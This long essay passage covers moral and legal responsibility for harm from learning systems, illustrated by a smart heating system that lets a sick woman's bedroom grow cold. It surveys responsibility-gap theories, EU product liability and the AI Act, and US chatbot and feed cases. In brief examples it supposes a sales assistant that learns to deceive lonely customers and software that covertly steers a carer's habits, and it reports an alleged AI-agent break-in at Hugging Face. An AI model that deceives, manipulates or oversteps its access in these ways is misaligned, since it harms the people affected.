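Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would probably treat the broken hip as they treat the collapse of a well-built bridge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) report in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the two accept that nobody may be to blame for some failures, and see no moral problem as long as the technology reduces risk overall, minimises the risk to each person and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for a machine that learns. The objection is strong for autonomous weapons but weaker for a system that controls a bedroom, because doctors already know a good deal about how cold rooms affect people.

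Peter Königs takes a similar view, at least as Champagne (2025) quotes him in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*. He grants that responsibility gaps may arise, but only where the harm does not come from carelessness or malice. A company that cuts corners is still to blame, so it keeps its incentive to take care. Königs can therefore accept Matthias's conclusion but deny that it is worrying.

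Champagne thinks this is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers nobody. He argues that if it is good to be able to hold people responsible, it must be bad to be unable to. He also denies that makers can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine does. But by true autonomy he means something close to free will, and he says nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions. On that definition, neither the heating system nor Matthias's lifts would create a gap, though Champagne uses the lifts as an example of one. His point about the word "gap" does not settle much either, because if it means that nobody bears blame when somebody ought to, then a gap is bad by definition, but the broken hip may not involve one.

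Tigard (2020) argues something close to this in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If the harm traces back to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If it does not, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then the demand for someone to blame was unfounded, and the lack of anyone who deserves blame is not a gap.

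This ignores how the situation came about. In an older building, a caretaker might have set the heating and knocked on the door of anyone he had not seen for a few days. If the landlord replaces him with software, there may be no appropriate person to blame when something goes wrong, because the landlord has abolished the job of the person who could have been blamed. The son could reasonably object to the replacement even if he accepted that nobody now deserved blame for the cold.

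Tigard also suggests that people may sometimes hold machines responsible in certain ways. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) goes further and argues that machines can deserve blame. It defends a sense of responsibility in which conduct counts against an agent if it reveals what the agent cares about. Some future machine might meet that standard, but the heating system has no information about the woman's health, so it can hardly be callous about it.

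### More than one thing can go missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci complain that Matthias and most of his critics discuss only blame. They distinguish four gaps, which the cold bedroom example can illustrate with a few added details.

| Gap | What is missing | In the cold bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The engineer, the installer and the son each have an excuse |
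| Moral accountability | People who can explain to one another what they did and why | The engineer cannot tell the son why the setting reached 14°C |
| Public accountability | Officials who can justify a decision to citizens | The council owns the flat, but a private firm will not tell it how the software works |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job | Nobody on the design team thought about occupants who were ill |

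Matthias's premises concern only culpability, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that even the culpability gap is older than learning machines. Large bureaucracies have always been able to spread a decision over so many people that each has an excuse, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

Closing one gap may leave the others open. From a readable log, we might learn how the bedroom reached 14°C but not who should have been thinking about sick people. Active responsibility probably matters most here, because it is the only one of the four kinds that could have kept the woman warm.

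Kiener (2025) argues instead that there is an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for harm that AI causes. In the bedroom case, they might include the manager who chose the savings target, the engineer who let silence count as consent, the regulator who set no minimum temperature and perhaps the son, who did not telephone for three weeks. This describes the case better than saying that nobody is responsible. It would not comfort the son much, since each of them can point to the others, and someone looking for an answer can still feel that no one is answerable.

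*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be split into *epistemic responsibility gaps* and *control misalignments*. As the names suggest, the first is difficulty in knowing who is responsible, and the second is control that is not where it should be. The cold bedroom case involves both. Investigators could reduce the epistemic gap with better records, but the control misalignment began when the company put the only panel in the hall.

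Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the problem comes less from the technology than from an old disagreement about responsibility, particularly about how much attitudes such as resentment and gratitude matter. This seems right. The son's resentment makes sense if somebody disregarded his mother's welfare, as a company did when it let bedrooms fall to 14°C. The careful company whose radiator banged didn't disregard her welfare, however angry he may be about her hip.

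Some writers would still give the son a person to be angry with. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have argued that someone can volunteer in advance to take the blame for what a machine does, and Kiener has argued that someone can do so afterwards. Both proposals loosen the requirement that people must have knowledge and control to be blamed. A director who had signed to accept blame for what the system did in every bedroom would have to face the son and explain, and would have a strong motive to ask about minimum temperatures. But it would be odd to say that she deserved blame for the radiator merely because she had offered to accept that blame.

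### When it may be better that nobody is to blame

Danaher does not dispute the three premises, but he argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument concerns *tragic choices*, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. A doctor who can save only one of two patients faces such a choice, and may feel guilty whichever patient she saves.

Danaher says people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, they hand it to someone else, or they make it and live with the consequences. If they hand it to another person, that person then bears the burden. A machine feels no guilt, so delegating the choice to one can reduce the burden, but only if people then accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

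The original bedroom case involves no tragic choice, because a woman's lungs matter far more than a smaller gas bill. But suppose the boiler in a block of flats loses half its power on the coldest night of the year, leaving only enough heat for either her floor or one with newborn twins. A manager who had to choose might be troubled by the decision for years, but nobody would have to be if software made it under a rule the residents had agreed on.

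Danaher claims only that delegating a dilemma is sometimes better, and it may be here. His argument applies only if someone recognised the dilemma and decided to delegate it, so it does not help a company that never noticed its software was trading off savings against health.

### Why a court cannot censure a heating system

Hildebrandt argued in 2008 that punishment in a constitutional democracy expresses censure and treats the offender as someone who can understand that he did wrong and reply. She adopted the legal philosopher Antony Duff's idea that a trial should involve "reciprocal and rational engagement", and concluded from it that the accused must be sensitive to censure and able to stand trial and contest the charge.

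Medieval courts sometimes tried animals. A dog can learn not to steal food, but it cannot argue that the food was a gift, and it cannot repent. Hildebrandt thinks that dogs are conscious but cannot reflect on their actions as their own. Punishing a creature without that ability is only discipline. Likewise, a court could sensibly order a company to retrain its heating system, but it would not be censuring anything by doing so.

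Many legal systems punish companies, which also have no minds of their own, but a company has directors who can hear the accusation, dispute it in court and change the policy. If customers had been reporting freezing bedrooms for two winters and the directors had ignored them, a prosecutor could bring a case without a new theory of machine agency, but would still have to prove that the directors fell well below a proper standard of care. Gless, Silverman and Weigend show the difficulty using self-driving cars. After a fatal accident, the public will demand that someone answer for it, but such a car has no fully defined way of operating against which to judge what happened.

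Blame is even harder to assign when devices are networked. In Hildebrandt's example, a smart fridge and toaster order bread, and the shop delivers it to a neighbour who is fatally allergic to one of the ingredients. His own house usually orders bread at about that time, so he assumes the loaf is his, eats it and dies. Perhaps the fridge had data about his allergy from other fridges and could have triggered an alarm. His death results from exchanges among several devices, and no person controlled the whole chain.

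Hildebrandt rejects both criminal liability without fault and taking such harm out of criminal law altogether. Liability without fault may be suitable for compensation, but in criminal law it would mean convicting people without establishing that they were to blame. Removing the harm from criminal law would leave the technology to anyone rich enough to risk paying damages. She advises thinking twice before installing a network if responsibility for its effects would be too diffuse to trace. Like the best reply to Matthias, this moves the question of blame back to the people who decide to install the network.

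In *Criminal Liability and 'Smart' Environments*, Hildebrandt (2011) allowed that self-managing systems might one day develop a self that ought to answer for its actions in a criminal court. Such a system would need some empathy, the capacity to reflect on what its actions mean, and a share in human vulnerability and in the ambiguity of human language. An assistant does not meet these conditions just by producing a fluent apology.

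### The person whose surroundings steered him

Ambient intelligence also complicates the trial of human defendants. If smart surroundings can influence people's automatic behaviour without their noticing, as Hildebrandt fears, a defendant may have done wrong partly because of that influence.

In a different version of the case, the son lives with his mother and checks on her every two hours, often turning up the heating. The software is designed to reduce such corrections, and it learns that he makes fewer of them when the hall is dark and music is playing in the kitchen. It starts dimming the hall and playing music there. By February he is checking on her only twice a day, and after she falls ill, prosecutors charge him with neglect.

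He seems somewhat less blameworthy than a son who drifted away without such influence. People would make some allowance if a friend had kept distracting him on purpose, and it makes little difference to him that this distraction came from software. But he knew that his mother was ill and that looking after her was his job. Nothing in the dark hall stopped him from asking himself when he had last seen her. His excuse would be much better if the house had also shown him a false reading of 20°C, because then he could have thought carefully about her and still reached the wrong conclusion.

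The evidence on steering does not help him much, because the OECD's thermostats and the covert chatbot had only modest effects. A defence lawyer would need to show that this house affected him far more strongly.

Courts would have reasons to hesitate even if she could. They generally ask whether a defendant had the state of mind the offence requires, and much less about how he came to have it. *R v Kingston* (1994) involved a stronger influence than a dim hall. A man had committed a sexual assault after someone else secretly drugged him, and he said the drug had removed his self-control. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this was no defence if he had still intended the act. The judges were also concerned that such a defence would be easy to invent and hard to disprove.

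American law recognises entrapment as a defence when officials induce someone to commit a crime he was not already disposed to commit. The defence does not usually cover inducement by private parties, such as the maker of a heating system.

Courts would also have to explain why a smart home should excuse people when a violent childhood or a bad neighbourhood usually does not. One possible answer is that somebody designed the home and profits from it. But this is a better reason to blame the manufacturer as well than to acquit the son, since blaming the manufacturer more does not require blaming him less.

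The argument has a better chance at sentencing, where judges can weigh circumstances that fall short of a defence. The son's lawyer could ask for a lighter sentence because the software had been undermining his good habits all winter. To prove it, she would need the records of what the software did with the lights and the music, which the manufacturer would probably have.

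## How liability law treats a product that goes on learning

The manufacturer's records would matter just as much if the mother sued for compensation. Her lawyer would have to fit what happened into a legal claim, but would not have to prove that an engineer or director deserved punishment. In the original case, the heating system cooled her bedroom to 14°C over three weeks while she was too ill to object, and her chest infection turned into pneumonia.

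She could sue in two main ways. Negligence law makes people pay for harm that their carelessness caused. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product caused, however careful the manufacturer was. Courts and legislatures developed both with products in mind that work in much the same way in every home, such as bottled drinks and boilers.

### Proving carelessness

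A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her harm, and that harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable.

The manufacturer's duty of care to her is the easy part to establish, even though her son bought the system. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the foundation of modern British negligence law, a friend had bought the ginger beer in which May Donoghue said she found a decomposed snail. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes this duty to the person who ultimately consumes its product.

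Reasonable care is harder to pin down. Heckman and Wobbrock (1999), in *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design*, an early legal guide for people who write software that acts on its own, describe one common test. It weighs the probability and severity of an injury against the burden of preventing it. As a formula, a company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden, P the probability of injury and L the loss. Suppose that, of the hundred or so customers each winter who are alone and too ill to object, the cold makes ten seriously worse, at a cost of £20,000 each, or £200,000 a winter in all. A rule that keeps occupied bedrooms at 18°C or above might cost £60,000 to write and test, plus £40,000 a winter in extra gas. On these invented figures, leaving the rule out was careless.

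Learning still makes carelessness harder to prove. When a plumber leaves a flue loose, an expert can point to the joint. The mother's heating system has no faulty part, and her bedroom was warm on the day her son installed it. Her lawyer has to show that a careful designer would not have made some much earlier decision, such as counting silence as agreement. The company may even have followed respectable advice, since Heckman and Wobbrock recommended slowing down an agent's adaptation so that people can supervise it. That makes sense for software that might do something drastic, but this bedroom was already cooling by less than a third of a degree a day.

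Heckman and Wobbrock also thought that an agent's ability to learn might be enough to excuse its designer, since nobody can reasonably foresee every adaptation to every user. If courts accepted this excuse, a company could protect itself by making its products less predictable. But the excuse does not follow from Heckman and Wobbrock's own rule, which requires a designer to foresee the nature of an injury but not its extent. Their example of an unforeseeable injury is an avalanche in the Swiss Alps set off by a laptop's beep, whereas illness is a foreseeable result of a cold bedroom.

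The exact way an injury happens need not be foreseeable either. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a lamp fell in and exploded, burning a boy. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords allowed his claim because burns are the kind of injury that paraffin lamps cause.

The careful company whose banging radiator led to a broken hip has a much better defence, because it would have had to foresee that noise could cause an injury.

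### Was it the cold?

Causation is the mother's biggest problem, since she was ill before the room got cold. Suppose that 10 in 100 people with her infection develop pneumonia in a room at 20°C, and 15 in 100 do so at 14°C. Of every fifteen who develop it in the cold, ten would have developed it anyway. If R is the ratio of the two risks, here 1.5, the chance that the cold caused a particular case is

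(R − 1) / R

or one third. An English court asks whether the cold was more likely than not to have caused the harm, so on statistics alone she would need a ratio above 2. Her doctor's evidence could improve her chances, particularly if she claims only that the cold made her pneumonia worse.

She must also show that the software, rather than a draughty window or a visitor, lowered the temperature. A learning system may keep poor evidence of this. Nobody could later use the running averages in Mozer's house, for example, to work out what happened on a particular evening.

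The company might also argue that she was partly at fault because she never objected. In most American states, according to Heckman and Wobbrock, a court reduces the compensation by the victim's share of the fault, and some states refuse any payment once that share passes a threshold. But it would be harsh to hold her at fault when she was too weak to reach the control panel.

### Proving a defect

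Under strict product liability, the mother doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. She still has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, so the medical difficulty in proving her case remains.

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect makes one item differ from what its maker intended, so a system that ran exactly as written does not have one. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning, but a better manual would not have helped her reach the hall. That leaves a design defect, for which most states ask whether the maker could have removed the risk without seriously harming the product's usefulness, while some ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. She has a good argument under either test because the system had no minimum temperature.

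Learning causes more trouble over when a defect arose. Under the European rules of 1985, which Britain still follows in its Consumer Protection Act 1987, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. The company could argue that the 14°C setting arose two winters later. Her lawyer would reply that the defect was the lack of a minimum temperature, which was there from the start. That is a good reply here, but it would fail if an update had introduced the fault.

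It had also long been unclear whether software is a product. Heckman and Wobbrock explained that American strict liability covered tangible products but not services or information. In a 1991 decision about a mushroom guide whose readers had fallen ill, a court suggested that software might count as a product, but no court had followed that suggestion by 1999. The heating system is a tangible product, but if it learns on the company's servers, the company could call the learning a service.

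### A directive for products that change

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) deals with most of these points. It replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which left products launched that day under neither law, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the text that went forward for adoption, counts software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, add that this holds whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. A digital service also counts as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer supplies it or consents to its supply. One example in the recitals is a service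 that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge, so a company that heats a bedroom from its servers could hardly claim to be outside the rules. The rules do not cover the contents of an e-book or mere source code.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider how any ability to go on learning after the sale affects the product. It must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, as in the recitals' example of a smart home. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should therefore remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

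This comes close to answering Matthias, who thought that unpredictable learning leaves nobody responsible, though it concerns payment rather than blame. But the articles list learning as one of several circumstances to consider, and a recital cannot override an article. A system that learns something surprising and harmful is therefore not automatically defective.

The cold bedroom should meet the test for a defect fairly easily. The test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, and most people would expect a heating system not to let an occupied bedroom fall to 14°C in January. The company could not avoid liability by warning of the danger in its manual, because under the recitals a warning cannot cure an otherwise defective product. The banging radiator is less certain. People put up with noisy pipes, and a court might well decide that a system that occasionally causes them is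 safe enough.

### After the sale

The directive largely closes the gap in liability for defects that arise after the sale. It treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates. During that time, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by proving that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was software or a connected service under its control, or the lack of an update needed for safety. The recitals include machine-learning algorithms among the possible causes.

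This rule has a sound basis, because a company that can still change a product can also repair it. If the heating company had noticed in December that some occupied bedrooms were falling below 16°C, it could have sent every system a minimum temperature overnight.

If learning substantially modifies a product, the recitals treat the product as entering the market again at that moment. The general ten-year limit on claims would then restart, and a system sold before December 2026 might come under the new rules. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates, changes or increases a hazard. A manufacturer that foresaw how learning might change its product could therefore be free of claims sooner than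 one that did not.

In most countries, a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. This defence does not depend on what the manufacturer's own engineers knew. It would not help the heating company, because the dangers of cold rooms were already known and, in 1998, Mozer had published a system that treated silence as consent. It might help a company whose system caused harm through an effect that no researcher had yet described.

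### Getting at the evidence

The mother still has to prove her case, but the directive helps her. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the system was defective. It must also presume a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.

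A further presumption helps claimants when the technology is complicated. If proving a defect or causal link would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that the defect or link is likely. The court must then presume it exists, though the company may try to rebut the presumption. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty and add that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works.

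How much this helps a claimant depends on the country. German courts normally require something close to certainty, so having to show only a likelihood makes a claim much easier to prove. It may make very little difference in Ireland, where a claimant ordinarily has to show that something is more likely than not. It also might not help the mother if the best medical evidence put the chance that the cold caused her pneumonia at one third.

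Her son did not telephone for three weeks, but a company cannot reduce what it owes her on the grounds that a third party's failure contributed to the damage. If several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim the whole amount from any of them. The terms of sale cannot take these rights away from her.

### Three laws and a late start

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve other states as having drafts. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), bringing the total to at least four, and others may have finished during the autumn. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that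 Ireland had still published no draft on 4 December, although its government had indicated that it would meet the deadline.

The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Someone injured in a country without the new law would have to rely on the old national rules, which judges would try to read in line with the directive, or perhaps sue the state for being late.

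The national versions also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the defence based on the state of knowledge, and that Finnish and Swedish proposals set a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty. Germany will let courts order disclosure from third parties. This could be useful in a smart home, where a supplier or energy company may hold many of the relevant records, but A&O Shearman points out that third parties may withhold trade secrets and that their failure to disclose creates no presumption of a defect. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that the law professor Gerhard Wagner told a parliamentary hearing in April that he doubted whether a national parliament could extend disclosure this far.

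In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for negligence, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. It could have helped people with claims that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, and Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, connects the withdrawal with a wider retreat from regulation. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims about AI.

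Britain is moving in the same direction as the EU but more slowly. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Commission's final report is expected in late 2027, after which the government will decide whether to legislate.

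### Duties before anyone is hurt

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems in advance, while liability law deals with harm afterwards. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" show "adaptiveness after deployment", so a system that stopped learning before its sale can still count as one.

The Act has a specific rule on feedback loops. Developers of a high-risk system that goes on learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. The rule fits a recruitment program that rejects women and then learns from the resulting list of successful employees. It fits less well with the thermostat that gets its occupant used to the cold, because it is unclear whether a gradually falling temperature is a "biased output".

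The thermostat is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list includes safety components in the supply of gas, heating and electricity, but not ordinary controls in a flat. A program might count as high-risk if it were a safety part of a gas boiler that needed independent approval. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for systems on the list from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in separately regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

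The postponement also affects injured people. Under the product liability directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement, but claimants cannot rely on the postponed requirements until those apply.

For high-risk systems that keep learning, the Act lets a provider describe beforehand how the system may change. Changes within that description do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment. The provider does not have to predict every outcome, but it has a reason to set limits on outcomes, such as a minimum temperature of 18°C.

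### A ban that covers effects

One part of the Act has applied to AI of every risk level since February 2025. It bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

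The words "or the effect" matter when nobody planned a system's behaviour. The Act's recitals confirm that a company need not have intended the harm. Suppose a shopping assistant learns by trial and error that telling lonely customers "only one left" at midnight makes them borrow money to buy things. The company could not defend itself merely by saying that it had only asked the assistant to increase sales.

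The company could still argue about the word "purposefully", since no person chose the false message. The ban also covers deceptive techniques, so a false statement falls under it more easily than a dimmed light does. Under the recitals, an intention to distort behaviour is not presumed when the distortion results from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. Foreseeability therefore still matters, though the company would have trouble describing its own program's learning as an outside factor.

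Continuous operation creates a more basic difficulty, because the ban requires a decision, and neither the man who gets used to a room at 18° nor the sick woman ever makes one. The law covers a system that pushes someone into a bad loan, but it does not clearly cover one that changes what a person wants over a winter without ever asking her anything.

### Feeds and chatbots in American courts

Heckman and Wobbrock imagined a program called Stockbroker Stanley, a well-dressed cartoon adviser whose bad tips cost thousands of people their money. They suggested that its designers might face claims for misrepresentation, because people overestimate the competence of human-looking programs. But product liability would probably not have covered the losses, since most American states did not allow strict liability claims for purely financial harm.

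Recent cases concern injuries and deaths, and their outcomes depend largely on whether a claim is about a service's design or the content people see on it. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for those about the ideas or expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. No appeal court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other courts.

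Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, also protects feeds. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. In *M.P. v. Meta*, the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's ranking software had radicalised the killer. A federal appeals court rejected her product liability claim in February 2025, reasoning that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them. It also held that she had not adequately alleged that Facebook caused her injuries. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October.

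Another federal appeals court had taken nearly the opposite view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking challenge. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression and that Section 230 did not protect them.

The first jury verdict on the design of such services came in Los Angeles in March 2026. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling, and the judge told the jury not to consider the content of the posts and videos she had seen. The judge had earlier rejected the product liability claims and let the negligence claims proceed, so the verdict did not establish that a feed is a product. Both companies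 said they would appeal.

Separating design from content works for endless scrolling, which is the same for everybody, but it is much harder for a personalised feed that has learned to show one girl more and more videos about dieting. The harm lies in the pattern, which the company's software produced from other people's videos, and the courts have not agreed on whether that pattern counts as design or content. A heating system doesn't raise this question because nobody regards the temperature of a room as speech.

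Foreseeability is also in dispute in a suit that California filed on 16 November 2026. California alleges that OpenAI's inadequate safeguards made its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face foreseeable. No court has yet decided the question.

### Does existing law suffice?

Many lawyers think courts can handle learning systems with the rules they have. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has drafted a statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. According to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*, much of the statement analyses how courts would apply the ordinary negligence rules on duty, standard of care and causation to autonomous technology. The Law Commission is less confident, and Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* reports its view that the present British rules could leave "liability gaps".

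For physical injury, the first group seems mostly right about the principles. A competent court could decide the cold bedroom case on the ground that the danger of cold was foreseeable. But sound principles do little to help a claimant who cannot see the company's records or afford an expert to interpret them. The most useful parts of the new directive are therefore probably the rules on disclosure and on defects that arise after the sale.

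Narrowed choice alone, however, does not give anyone a claim under the directive, which compensates for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Its recitals state that purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it. Drivers who overpay because two pricing programs have settled on a high price lose only money, so they have no claim. The grandmother whose television stopped offering the local news has no claim either, nor does the man who has got used to a cool room and remains healthy.

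The law gives such people some protection. European data protection law lets a person claim compensation for non-material damage if a company processed her data unlawfully, although she must show that she suffered some damage. Consumer law can punish deception without proof that any one customer fell ill. In the same week as the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, and Meta said it would appeal that decision too. But these laws apply only where there is an unlawful use of data or an unfair practice, and a television that hides an unpopular programme may involve neither.

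There are good reasons not to compensate people every time their choice is narrowed. A bookshop narrows its customers' choice whenever it picks books for its window, and a court could not sensibly put a price on each book left out. The loss to any one person is also usually small. If 200,000 households each lost £10 worth of comfort in a winter, the total would be £2 million, but few households would sue over £10.

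A group action could solve the problem of small claims, but only if its members knew they had lost something. The woman with pneumonia knows she was ill and can ask why, but the grandmother thinks the television doesn't receive the local news, so she probably wouldn't claim compensation even if the law gave her a right to it.

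## Ways of giving people back knowledge and control

People cannot seek compensation for a loss they never discover, so other remedies try to help them notice and change what a smart environment is doing. Much of the thinking behind these remedies starts from a comparison with written law.

A block of flats might have a printed rule against running washing machines after ten at night. A nurse who comes home at eleven can read the rule and break it. If the landlord tries to fine her, she can argue in court that the rule is unreasonable or was never meant for a machine as quiet as hers. If software cuts the power to the machines at ten instead, she cannot break the rule to wash her uniform, and she has no fine to challenge.

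Rouvroy and Poullet (2017) point out that law works mostly after the event, through checks and punishment, and never achieves complete obedience. Technology can work beforehand and may achieve complete obedience. People can still contest what it does, but they find this hard to organise because the system is opaque and its operation seems self-evident. *Three types of normativity*, from Hildebrandt's COHUBICOL research project, links the openness of law to the ambiguity of language. The nurse could argue about what counts as "unreasonable noise" under a ban, but she has nothing to argue about when the power cuts out at ten. She has lost *contestability*, the practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed.

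### Norms that invite and norms that enforce

Hildebrandt (2008), in *Legal and Technological Normativity*, defines a technological norm as any feature of a technology that induces, enforces, inhibits or rules out some behaviour, whether or not a designer intended it. Her definition therefore covers a schedule that a building learned by itself.

Hildebrandt adapts a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. A *regulative* rule governs something people can do whether or not they follow the rule, so a driver who breaks the speed limit is still driving. A *constitutive* rule determines whether they have done it at all, so a couple who fail to register their marriage are not married. In her regulative example, an energy-saving home displays how much electricity each appliance is using, which the occupants can ignore. In her constitutive example, the home blocks the washing machine for the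 rest of the day once the occupants pass a limit. Written law can take away a tired driver's licence but cannot physically stop them driving, whereas a car that detects fatigue can stop the engine.

Hildebrandt's distinction is useful, but it only covers how forceful a norm is, not whether people can see it. Lights that dim at half past nine to clear a common room are merely regulative by her definition, because residents can still stay. Yet the lights are harder to dispute than a washing machine that displays "blocked until tomorrow", because the norm is less visible.

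### Removing the chance to do wrong

The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword has concentrated on the forceful kind. *Is code destined to supersede law* lists three ways he thinks technology can combine with law. People can govern by rules with technical help, as when a manager checks a noise meter. Machines can apply the rules, as when software issues fines. The third way, *technological management*, makes the unwanted act impossible, as when a washing machine has no power. *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* (Lucy, 2024) suggests that familiar legal systems are already moving from law towards this third way.

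According to Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, people then lose two chances to shape the moral character of their community, because they no longer have a say in what the rules are or a choice about whether to comply. He starts from the prison chaplain in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, who objects to a treatment for violent criminals precisely because it works. Brownsword holds only that it is better to do right for the right reason than through conditioning. He does not agree with the chaplain that freely chosen wrong is better than conditioned good behaviour, and he admits that potential victims may not find his position very comforting.

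Brownsword considers two compromises but reaches no firm conclusion. One would use technology only to catch offenders, but near-certain detection would leave people obeying out of fear, and catching a murderer does not help the victim. The other would use technology to make only the most serious wrongs impossible.

The second compromise suits heating rather well. If a system cannot let an occupied bedroom fall below 18°C without the occupant's agreement, the landlord can no longer freeze a tenant. He also loses the chance to choose to treat the tenant decently, but that is hard to regret. The loss is more serious when a system takes an option away from the person it is supposed to protect, such as an adult who likes sleeping in a cold room. The other chance that Brownsword says people lose, to have a say in the rules, matters more in surroundings that learn, because patterns such as the heating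 that fades at ten arise without anyone proposing them or voting on them.

### Ambient Law

Hildebrandt argues that modern law already depends on a technology, the printing press, so she does not want to keep law and technology apart. In 2010 she and the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops proposed *Ambient Law*, which would build legal protection into the same systems that people need protection from. For example, a right to know how a company has profiled you achieves little if the profile is inside a thermostat that cannot display it, so Ambient Law would require the thermostat to be able to show you the profile. Hildebrandt later developed the idea under the name *legal protection by design*.

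In 2008 Hildebrandt set two conditions for putting norms into code. A democratic procedure must approve the norms, and the technology must let people contest how it applies them to their case. This differs from simply using software to enforce a law, as an electronic tag enforces bail. The washing machine might still stop at ten, but it would have to show the nurse the rule and let her dispute it, perhaps by running the machine anyway and recording her reason.

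European data protection law gives people some of this knowledge and control. Companies must design their systems with data protection in mind and make it as easy to withdraw consent as to give it. People can also contest some fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects, which a temperature change of a fifth of a degree would not have by itself.

A harder problem is that programs need exact instructions. A law requiring landlords to provide "adequate" heating lets a tenant argue that her illness makes 18°C inadequate, but a programmer implementing that law has to pick a number. Hildebrandt asks whether law can stay open to interpretation once it is written in code. It probably can if someone with authority can change the number for a particular tenant, though that brings back some of the delay and expense of going to court.

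### Corrections that teach too much

The simplest remedy is a manual override. It works at once and the user does not have to understand the system, but a learning system usually also uses the override as training data. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a home assistant that turns a request such as "make the bedroom ready for sleep" into commands for the air conditioner, the humidifier and a lamp. The user reviews the whole plan once, and any changes she makes update both the assistant's stored tasks and its profile of her preferences. The assistant can also apply a preference learned from one device to another. If it has learned from the air conditioner that "cool" means 22°C to her, it can set a fan to match.

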